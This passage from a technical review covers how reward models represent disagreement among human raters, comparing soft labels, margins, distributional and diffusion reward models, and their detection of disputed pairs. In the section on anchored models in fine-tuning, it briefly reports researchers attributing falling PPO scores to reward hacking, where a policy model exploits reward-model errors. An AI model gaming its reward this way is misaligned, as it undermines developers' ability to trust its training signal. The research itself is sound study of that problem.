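If every pair has the same number of votes and there are no ties, training on soft labels is equivalent to training on each vote separately. Zhang and colleagues therefore came close to testing soft labels when they trained models on every vote. On MultiPref, using every vote lowered the average probability the Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it scored higher, from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on tied pairs. Because the probabilities fell on both kinds of pair, the change doesn't help a developer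 pick out the pairs that divide raters.

Fang, Han and colleagues (*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, 2026) compared the two kinds of label directly, using Llama models with 3 billion parameters. Soft labels produced smaller gaps, as expected. They judged the resulting probabilities by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

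When Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref and tested on PPE-P, a benchmark for reward models, soft labels gave a better Brier score than majority labels, 0.236 against 0.295. The majority-label model was so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have scored better. Soft labels also gave higher accuracy, 59.3% against 57.1%. On RewardBench, another benchmark, majority labels did better, with 75.9% accuracy against 71.7% and a slightly better Brier score. When the team trained on HelpSteer3 instead, soft labels did a little better on both benchmarks. These results support soft labels mainly as a way to reduce overconfidence, though that benefit depends on the test.

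Research on classifying offensive text also suggests that soft labels have limited benefits. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared them with majority labels on hate-speech data and found no significant improvement on disputed posts. Soft labels did reduce the model's average confidence in its errors at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, from 0.71 to 0.65. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), models trained on soft labels to recognise sexism in Arabic comments ranked contested comments slightly above unanimous ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a random contested comment ranks above a random unanimous one, was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple baseline based on word frequencies. The paper concludes that detecting disagreement may require a model trained for that purpose.

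In principle, a model can learn the probabilities expressed by soft labels from just one vote per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes two ways to use 50,000 labels to train an AI judge, either ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts or one on each of 50,000. Single labels can work if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true probability. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has this property. A model could therefore use single votes on many similar prompts to learn how opinion splits, provided the votes come from a varied group of raters and the model generalises well. The labels in this study came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results can't show how well the approach works with human raters.

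### Margins

Another repair keeps the single human label but asks for a wider gap when raters are likely to agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, added a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\right)$$

The researchers couldn't afford to collect more human votes, so they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge each pair of answers ten times, with random sampling to imitate a group of raters. The margin is 1 if all ten judgments agree, 0.8 if they split 9–1, and 0 if they split 5–5. When the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, raising the margin from 0 to 1 increases the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes harder to widen the gap between their scores.

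On a pair with a 5–5 split, the margin is zero and only the ordinary loss remains. That loss keeps falling as the score gap widens in favour of the response the one human label prefers. A margin therefore makes the gap on contested pairs smaller only relative to agreed pairs, whereas a soft label of 0.5 pulls the two scores together.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs from six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers. It barely changed on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer. The biggest improvement was on 25 pairs from PRISM, a dataset the model hadn't trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. It fell slightly on two of the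 four datasets used in training.

These are small samples, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin. The researchers downloaded the baseline reward model but trained the new one themselves, choosing the best of several learning rates. They didn't report results for a model trained the same way without the margin. The synthetic votes are another weakness, because ten samples from one language model reflect its uncertainty as well as any information it has about how people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can approximate the variety of human preferences.

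### What a small gap can mean

Even if soft labels or margins worked perfectly, a small gap could mean either that two answers are equally good or that they divide raters. Padmakumar and colleagues describe both situations. Some prompts allow several correct answers, so people can prefer different ones for good reasons. In other cases, the two answers are paraphrases of each other, so raters have little reason to prefer either.

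In the earlier examples, four raters split 2–2 over the religious joke, and all four called the pair about five miles in kilometres a tie. If a tie counts as half a vote for each side, both pairs get the same soft label of 0.5, and the best gap for both is zero.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) excludes ties when it calculates soft labels from MultiPref-style votes. Excluding ties removes the kilometres pair from training but doesn't give the model a way to represent the difference.

 

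A Bradley-Terry model represents a pair of answers only by the gap between their scores, so further training can't resolve whether a small gap means the answers are equivalent or the raters disagree. This ambiguity often doesn't matter for choosing an answer, because the policy model gets about the same reward for either one, but it matters a great deal for flagging. The answers in the kilometres pair are paraphrases and need no attention, while either answer to the joke request will displease half of the raters. A developer who flagged every small gap would collect paraphrases along with real disputes, and would miss disputed pairs with large gaps. Separating these cases requires a second output that predicts how much raters' judgments of each answer will vary.

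## Reward models that output a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model takes a prompt and an answer, as an ordinary reward model does, but outputs a probability distribution over scores. The centre of the distribution is the answer's score, and its width is the predicted spread. The simplest design needs only one more output to represent the width, but ordinary preference labels barely constrain it because they record only which answer won. Later designs therefore use more information, such as ties, strength of preference, ratings or quality thresholds.

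### The 2023 models

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two designs under the name distributional preference learning. Both need only ordinary preference pairs.

The mean-and-variance model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. It treats a rater's score for the answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and deviation, and assumes that the rater prefers whichever answer gets the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

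$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, as in Bradley-Terry training.

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.76. The loss is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 1.43 if the rater chose B. If both standard deviations are 3, the probability falls to 0.59, and the losses are 0.52 and 0.90. Wider distributions reduce the loss when the prediction is wrong and increase it when the prediction is right, so training should widen them where votes conflict.

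The categorical model has no bell curve. The developer picks $n$ evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$, and the model outputs a probability for each. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of equal scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i>j} p(u_i\,|\,A)\,p(u_j\,|\,B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} p(u_i\,|\,A)\,p(u_i\,|\,B)$$

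This model can represent raters who split into two camps. It could give a religious joke a 50% chance of the lowest score and a 50% chance of the highest, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean would peak at a middle score that no rater gave.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the models on the simulation in which answers numbered 0.8 and above delight half the raters and are worthless to the rest. The predicted distributions were wide for those answers, as they should be. On real preference data, the researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the text explains:

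$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is how much the mean scores vary from answer to answer, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average predicted variance. Hidden context should lower $r^2$. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on comparisons of helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness, and 0.53 on data that mixed the two criteria. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

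Both models thus detected the conflict that the researchers had put into the data, but their estimates of how much hidden context each dataset contained differed. On the helpfulness data, the estimated share of variation due to hidden context was 11% with one model and 37% with the other. A developer could use $r^2$ to compare datasets with the same type of model, but the number has little meaning by itself.

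### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Fang and colleagues prove that the mean-and-variance model can change its outputs in two ways without changing any predicted preference. It can add the same constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. With means of 1 and 0 and deviations of 1 and 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-0}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) = 0.76$$

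Doubling all four numbers gives

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2-0}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) = 0.76$$

The two versions make identical predictions about votes, so no number of votes can show which is right. Statisticians call quantities that the data can't determine non-identifiable. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by using the same fixed amount of noise for every answer, so it can't represent spread.

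If one factor applied to the whole dataset, it would do little harm. Every predicted spread would be twice as large, and the developer could double the threshold for a flag. The trouble is that raters compare answers to the same prompt. They never compare advice about a necklace with a description of hot pots. For any positive function $c(x)$ and any function $b(x)$ of the prompt, the outputs

$$c(x)\,\mu(x,y)+b(x) \quad\text{and}\quad c(x)\,\sigma(x,y)$$

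predict the same votes as $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because both answers in a pair share the prompt $x$. The scale can therefore differ from prompt to prompt. This is an inference from the formula, since Fang and colleagues state their result only for constants that apply to all the data.

Votes between pairs of answers don't determine the scale of a reward model's scores, which undermines any comparison of spreads across prompts. Suppose that 76% of raters prefer answer A to answer B on both a prompt about necklaces and a prompt about hot pots. A model could give the two answers means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 on the necklace prompt, and means of 5 and 0 with standard deviations of 5 on the hot pot prompt. It would fit both sets of votes perfectly. A developer who flagged standard deviations above 3 would flag only the hot pot prompt, although the votes contain no evidence that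 it is more divisive.

A real network computes every output with the same weights, so similar prompts probably get similar scales. This smooths the predicted spread but doesn't make it correct. The scale can drift upwards from questions about code to requests for poems without changing the loss.

Dividing the combined deviation by the gap between the means removes the unknown scale, but it also removes the new information. The inverse of this ratio determines the predicted vote share, which a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels already provides. When raters split evenly, equal means fit the votes whatever the deviations are. If a tie counts as half a vote for each side, the model still cannot distinguish the joke pair from the kilometres pair in the earlier example, even with its second output.

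The categorical model has the same weakness, and a second one is that its loss depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. If a developer spaced the scores unevenly, with a huge gap between the fourth and fifth, training would produce the same probabilities, but the variance computed from them would be very different.

Collecting more answers to each prompt helps. With $n$ answers, the model has $2n - 2$ unknowns, because each answer has a mean and a standard deviation but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Comparing every pair of answers gives $n(n-1)/2$ vote shares, which is too few for two or three answers and first matches the number of unknowns at four, with six of each. So a developer would need several votes on each of the six pairs among four answers just to estimate which answers to that prompt are more divisive than others, and would have to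 assume that the scores follow normal distributions. Estimation was easier in the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues because it compared answers from the whole range with each other, without dividing them among prompts.

Experiments with real data are consistent with this problem. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 vote shares, its predicted means and deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the deviations added little information beyond the means. The model performed about as well as a Bradley-Terry model, and they report that Evan Frick's 2025 thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, found a similar result.

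The remaining designs get around the problem by using other labels or by imposing a scale.

| Design | Output for each answer | Training labels | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance (2023) | Mean and standard deviation | Which answer won | Nothing |
| Categorical (2023) | Probability of each of $n$ scores | Which answer won | Nothing, and the spacing is an assumption |
| Mean and variance (2025) | Mean and standard deviation | Every vote, with ties and strength | Cut-offs between kinds of vote |
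| Five-way classifier (2025) | Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | Every rater's rating | The rating scale |
| Two anchors (2026) | Mean and standard deviation | Vote shares, and whether each answer is bad, middling or good | Two quality thresholds |
| Diffusion (2026) | Random samples from a distribution of any shape | Ratings, or fixed scores for winners and losers | The ratings or the fixed scores |

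### Using ties and strength of preference

Zhang and colleagues kept the normal distributions but trained on every rater's full vote. Their model predicts five possible votes from the difference between a rater's scores for A and B. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more as a significant preference for A. The cut-offs for B are the same but negative.

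The predicted share of each vote is the area under the normal curve within that vote's range. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares, which is zero when they match.

The cut-offs solve much of the scale problem, although Zhang and colleagues don't present them as a solution to it. The table shows what happens to the earlier example when all four numbers double, assuming the two scores are independent.

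| Means and deviations | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0, both deviations 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 and 0, both deviations 2 | 57% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 11% |

A's score is still higher 76% of the time in both rows, but the votes now differ. The larger scale halves the share of ties and nearly triples the share of strong votes for B. A developer with enough votes could tell which row is right. The scale is the same for every prompt because the cut-offs are.

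The extra labels also separate the joke pair from the kilometres pair, even though the two responses in each pair have equal mean scores. If the difference between a rater's scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts 95% ties, which fits the two kilometres paraphrases. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong votes, split evenly between the two responses. That is much closer to the joke pair's two strong votes each way, though a single bell curve can't reproduce them exactly.

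The votes on one pair determine the standard deviation of the score difference, but not how much each answer contributes to it. For example, independent scores with deviations of 1 and 1 give the same deviation for the difference as scores with deviations of 1.4 and 0.2. Developers can flag the pair without knowing this split, but to find out which answer is the divisive one, they must rely on what the model has learned from other pairs.

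Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a rater's two scores are independent. Raters judge similar answers similarly, so the researchers gave the difference a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. They set $\rho$ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tuned on held-out data.

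Two nearly identical jokes about a religion can both be divisive and still tie with every rater, because half the raters like both and half dislike both. If each joke's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model treats the scores as independent, it predicts only 19% ties, and training wrongly shrinks the standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts 54% ties, so there is less pressure to shrink them.

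But the share of ties is a crude measure of correlation. In the earlier example of strict and lenient raters, the scores for the two answers rise and fall together perfectly, but nobody called a tie, so this method would set the correlation to zero. Calculating the correlation also requires votes on the pair itself, which don't exist for a new pair, so Zhang and colleagues used the correlation only in training.

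When trained on all votes, the new model agreed with raters' choices 66.4% of the time on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. The 2023 version, which ignored ties and strength of preference, reached only 53.3% and 57.4% when trained on the same votes. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels did about as well as the new model (66.3% and 68.3%). The new model was also better at detecting diverging pairs.

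The poor accuracy of the 2023 version probably isn't inherent in its loss. In the original experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, its accuracy on helpfulness was similar to a standard reward model's (68.4% against 68.2%). Zhang and colleagues changed the labels, the loss and the treatment of correlation together, so their comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. The algebra suggests that the labels strongly affect the spread, but no result isolates their effect.

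### Learning from ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the individual 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2 instead of on comparisons. For each answer, the classifier outputs a probability for each rating, and training brings these probabilities close to the shares of raters who gave each rating. The loss is again the KL divergence.

A classifier that predicts the probability of each rating is the most direct of the designs. It can learn a standard deviation of 2 for an answer that four raters scored 1, 1, 5 and 5, and 0 for one that they all scored 3. The scale can't drift, because the classifier predicts over the same fixed ratings on every prompt. It can represent ratings that cluster around two scores as well as one, and it can score a single answer without comparing it to another.

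Zhang and colleagues predicted which of two answers raters prefer by comparing the average ratings implied by the classifier's probabilities. The predictions matched raters' choices 65.9% of the time, slightly below the 66.9% to 68.3% of single-score models on the same dataset, but the classifier detected diverging pairs better than any other model in the study.

The approach needs ratings, which MultiPref-style comparisons don't provide, and it counts the difference between strict and lenient raters as disagreement. The loss also doesn't account for the order of the ratings. If every rater gave a 5, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 4 or on 1, although putting it on 1 implies a much wider spread.

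Simpler ratings may be enough to train such a model. According to Fang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained a categorical model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) using labels that mark each answer as good, normal or bad.

### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues use similar labels to fix the scale of a mean-and-variance model. They set two quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and give each answer two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, that record whether its score reaches each threshold. An answer that reaches neither is bad, one that reaches only the lower threshold is middling, and one that reaches both is good.

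Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a score for the answer reaches the lower and the upper threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

These are two equations with two unknowns. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a distance from the mean, the solution is

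$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of scores for an answer reach the lower one and 50% reach the upper one. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0. The standard deviation is $2/(1-0) = 2$ and the mean is $-1 + 2\times 1 = 1$.

Another answer might also reach the upper threshold half the time but reach the lower one 98% of the time. Its mean is still 1, but $z_1$ is about 2, so its standard deviation is only 1. Half of its scores still count as good, but only 2% count as bad, instead of 16%. Using two thresholds makes it possible to distinguish a high mean from a small standard deviation, which a single threshold couldn't do. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also prevent the scale from changing between prompts.

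Fang and colleagues point out that if the thresholds are too close together, the two labels are almost redundant, and if they are too extreme, nearly every answer gets the same label.

Training combines two losses. The first applies the mean-and-variance formula to soft labels from the raters' comparisons. The second, the anchor loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer's quality class. That probability is $1-q_1$ for a bad answer, $q_1-q_2$ for a middling one and $q_2$ for a good one. The anchor loss had a weight of 0.1 in the experiments with language models.

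Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true mean and deviation of every answer. The model with anchors recovered both, while models trained only on comparisons did not. The anchored model still clearly outperformed the unanchored one when they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

### Where the anchor labels came from

Human raters could supply anchor labels by sorting answers into bad, middling and good. Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. One set came from a Skywork reward model, and two came from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and following instructions, and the researchers took a weighted average. They labeled answers below the 25th percentile of the scores as bad and those above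 the 75th as good.

They trained on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM's ten votes on each pair come from ten reward models rather than human raters. The table shows how often the smallest models tested (1 billion parameters) picked the better answer on two benchmarks. The unanchored and anchored columns are for mean-and-variance models, with anchors from Skywork.

| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Unanchored | Anchored |
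|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| | PPE-P | 55.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| | PPE-P | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| | PPE-P | 59.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| PersonalLLM | RewardBench | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| | PPE-P | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% |

Anchors improved RewardBench accuracy on every dataset, though only slightly on PersonalLLM. The gain was largest on MultiPref, where the baselines did worse than guessing between two answers. On PPE-P, anchors added about 2 points at most. The pattern was similar for larger models trained on MultiPref. At 8 billion parameters, Skywork anchors raised accuracy from 78.3% to 82.9% on RewardBench and from 60.9% to 61.3% on PPE-P. At 3 billion parameters, the model with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 58.2%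 on PPE-P, below the 59.3% of a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels.

Some of the improvement may come from the knowledge in the anchor labels rather than from modeling variance. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. None of the baselines had access to its judgments, so a fairer test would give a Bradley-Terry model the same labels. Some anchored models outscored their source, so copying can't explain all of the improvement. For example, the smaller DeepSeek judge scores 81.7% on RewardBench, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with the judge's labels reached 83.8%. But combining two sources of information about quality could produce that result even if the predicted variance were useless.

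These labels have a deeper problem as a measure of rater disagreement. In the theory, $q_1$ and $q_2$ describe how scores for one answer vary, and the simulation accordingly drew each anchor label from the answer's true distribution of scores. In the experiments with real data, each source gave an answer one fixed score, and the DeepSeek judges ran at a setting that minimises randomness. Even an answer that divided people evenly got a single label. If the reward model could predict those labels perfectly, the anchor loss would push every standard deviation towards zero. Any deviation the anchors support must therefore come largely from the difficulty of predicting the AI's label, which is a form of model uncertainty.

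Human disagreement entered only through the soft labels, which can't determine the spread by themselves. The researchers also discarded pairs on which the votes split exactly evenly, such as the religious joke. They found that anchors weakened the correlation between predicted means and deviations. But on the real datasets they measured accuracy, cross-entropy and Brier scores, none of which shows whether the predicted deviation matches the spread of human judgments. The two-anchor method is a sound way to make variance identifiable, but its value for predicting rater disagreement will remain untested until someone trains it on anchor labels from several people per answer.

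### Anchored models in fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to choose among answers from a policy model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and to train that model. The reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results on 500 held-out prompts.

For best-of-N selection, each reward model chose among N of the 64 answers generated for each prompt, with N up to 64. UltraRM scored the anchored models' choices higher than those of any baseline, and models with Skywork anchors did best. Favouring answers with a smaller predicted deviation improved the scores further.

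They then fine-tuned the policy model on 20,000 prompts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores held up throughout training with anchored reward models. The scores soon fell with majority-label Bradley-Terry models and unanchored mean-and-variance models, although both types had done about as well as soft-label Bradley-Terry models in best-of-N selection. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy model learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

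These results suggest that anchors make a reward model more robust as a training signal. They provide little evidence about pluralism, because UltraRM gives each answer a single score, which can't show whether the chosen answers were less divisive among people. Agreement between UltraRM and the anchored models could also partly reflect similar preferences among AI systems.

### Distributions with several peaks

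A normal distribution can show that raters differ but not that they form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by using a diffusion model, a technique best known from image generators. The model learns to remove noise from scores, and it can then generate new scores by starting from pure noise.

In training, the researchers mix the known score $r_0$ of an answer with random noise $\epsilon$:

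$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step $t$ runs up to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ rises, so the score contains more noise at later steps. A small network receives the noisy score, the step and a numerical summary of the prompt and answer. It predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error. The summary comes from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model whose weights stay fixed, so training takes little compute.

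The network samples a score for a new answer by starting from random noise and removing it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a rough distribution. If similar answers in the training data had scores near the top or bottom but rarely in between, the samples should form two clusters.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their reward model. The first learned from 569,000 examples, each scored on some of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The loss skips any quality for which an example has no score. The second learned from 273,000 preference pairs without scores, so the researchers assigned a target of 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the other. They also added a Bradley-Terry loss.

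The made-up targets give the preference version a fixed scale but provide no evidence of disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C. B's target is +0.5 when it beats C and −0.5 when it loses to A, so the denoising loss trains the network to predict a score distribution with two peaks for B, even though all raters agree. The scored version is therefore the better candidate for predicting rater disagreement.

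Wang and colleagues tested that version against the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. They used three measures to compare the model's samples with the distribution of human ratings for the same answer. One was the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gives every answer the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, it was 0.85, compared with 1.02 for the baseline, but the baseline did better on the other two measures.

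The model therefore learned something about how ratings vary from answer to answer, at least for helpfulness. But Wang and colleagues compared it only with simpler baselines, not with the obvious alternative, a five-way classifier, which can also represent any distribution over five ratings, including its peaks. They criticise categorical models for their coarse categories, but this isn't a drawback when raters have only five options.

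The samples fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings differed by at most 1 point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by 2 or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Clusters were more common when raters disagreed more, as they should be, but they still appeared for more than a third of answers with little disagreement.

It is also uncertain how often human opinion has several peaks. Wang and colleagues found separate clusters in 28% of the sets of helpfulness ratings, but HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per answer, and gaps easily appear by chance in such small samples. If opinion had a single peak, with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choosing the five ratings in order, three randomly chosen people would still leave an unused rating between two used ones 40% of the time. Showing that raters form camps would take many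 more ratings per answer.

The sampling procedure may also distort the spread. At each step, the network predicts the noise both with and without the summary of the text, and the procedure multiplies the difference by 7. A factor of 1 would give ordinary samples from the learned distribution. Larger factors strengthen the text's influence and, in image generation, usually reduce variety, so the spread probably depends partly on this choice.

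Used as an ordinary reward model, the scored version averaged 66.2 across benchmarks. ArmoRM, a single-score model trained on the same data, averaged 62.3. URM, which outputs a mean and a variance, averaged 66.1, and Skywork's newest model of similar size averaged 76.9. A policy model fine-tuned with the diffusion model's average score reached 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 71.5 for one fine-tuned with ArmoRM. Because the fine-tuning used only the average, this result supports the training method but doesn't show whether the predicted spread is useful.

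Wang and colleagues mention another design, which predicts quantiles, such as the scores below which a tenth and a fifth of judgments fall. It doesn't assume a bell curve either, but its predictions can contradict each other, with the lower quantile ending up above the higher one.

### Predicting each rater or group

If a developer knows which rater cast each vote, they can predict each rater's score and calculate the spread. Fang and colleagues cite several methods that learn separate reward functions for groups or users. These models can show which groups or users disagree with each other, and by how much.

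Models of individual raters need far more data about each rater, and most preference datasets don't record which rater cast each vote. Group models need less data, but Ali and colleagues found so much disagreement within each group that the gap between the average woman and the average man would greatly understate how much individual raters disagree.

Scores from separate Bradley-Terry models can also vary across raters whose predicted preferences are identical. Suppose one rater's model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another's gives them 12 and 11. The standard deviation of the scores for A is 5, but both models predict the same preference between A and B. A developer should instead measure the standard deviation of the gap between the two answers' scores, which is zero here because the gap is 1 for both raters.

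*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a set of reward functions without needing raters' identities. The share of functions that score one answer above another is trained to match the share of raters who prefer that answer. The individual functions needn't correspond to real people. These shares are comparable across prompts, but a 50–50 split can still mean either that raters are indifferent or that they disagree, unless the training labels distinguish the two.

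## From a predicted spread to a flag

A developer turns predicted spreads into flags by reducing each prediction to a single number, ranking the items by that number and marking those beyond a threshold. The scores that Zhang and colleagues tested rank items only slightly better than chance, so most flags would be wrong. This limits what a developer can safely do with a flagged item.

### One number for a pair, an answer, a prompt or a dataset

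For a pair of answers, Zhang and colleagues combine the means and standard deviations from their mean-and-variance model:

$$d(A,B) = |\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda\,(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

A low value signals disagreement. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the spread counts against the gap in means, and was tuned on 500 separate examples.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. If the two responses to the religious joke request each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the pair scores −3. The two kilometres paraphrases, with equal means and standard deviations of 0.2, score −0.4. The Canberra pair, with a gap of 3 and standard deviations of 0.3, scores 2.4. If $\lambda$ were 0, only the gap would count, and the joke and kilometres pairs would both score 0.

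The score ignores any correlation between a rater's two judgments. Two nearly identical divisive jokes would therefore also score −3 and be wrongly flagged, even though every rater might call them a tie.

For a single answer, they use the five-way classifier and multiply the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings, $p_1 \times p_5$. This is half the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the answer opposite extremes. Its maximum is 0.25, when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, and it is 0.04 when raters are spread evenly over all five ratings. Because the product detects only disputes that reach both ends of the scale, it is zero when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 4, even though the standard deviation (1.5) is larger than for the even spread (1.4).

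For a prompt, they average the product over answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from several models:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_1(y_i)\,p_5(y_i)$$

One very divisive answer can dominate this average. A prompt whose five answers have products of 0.20, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 averages 0.048, while a prompt whose five answers each have a product of 0.04 averages 0.04. The first prompt ranks higher, even though the second better fits the definition of a contested prompt because none of its answers satisfies everyone. A developer could also check the lowest product, since a low value suggests that at least one model produced an answer most raters could accept.

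The equivalent number for a whole dataset is $r^2$. In the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two. A developer who sees a similar drop after merging two datasets has reason to check whether raters were following different instructions.

$r^2$ stays the same if every mean and deviation doubles, so it avoids one part of the scale problem. But a model can add an arbitrary constant to each prompt's means, which changes how much the means vary across prompts and therefore changes $r^2$.

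In his talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detecting hidden context as the main use of distributional models. In his view, high variance should prompt developers to check their data for what the reward model is missing. This use of the prediction is modest, and it tolerates errors best because a person looks at each case before anything changes.

### How well the scores find disputed pairs

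Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well models detected substantially diverging pairs, in which each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it. They tested on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as the sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | not tested |
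| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | not applicable | 0.488 |
| Regression, every vote | not applicable | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 version | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, 2025 version | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | not applicable | 0.648 |

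All the single-score models fall between 0.40 and 0.49, and all the distributional models between 0.55 and 0.65. Training a single-score model on every vote instead of the majority label made little difference.

Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 is below 0.5, which means that the rule points the wrong way. Treating a *large* gap as the sign of disagreement would have given 0.600, almost as good as the best distributional model on MultiPref. This fits the earlier finding that answers which differ a lot draw strong votes in both directions. A developer would have needed some multi-rater data to know to reverse the rule, but the result suggests that detectors may partly be learning how different the two answers are.

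The test sets are also small. If HelpSteer2's test pairs are typical of the dataset, about 75 of the 500 are substantially diverging. With that many, a standard approximation of sampling error gives a range of about 0.58 to 0.72 for the five-way classifier's true AUROC, and about 0.51 to 0.65 for that of the 2025 mean-and-variance model. The classifier is probably the better detector, but this test is too small to confirm it.

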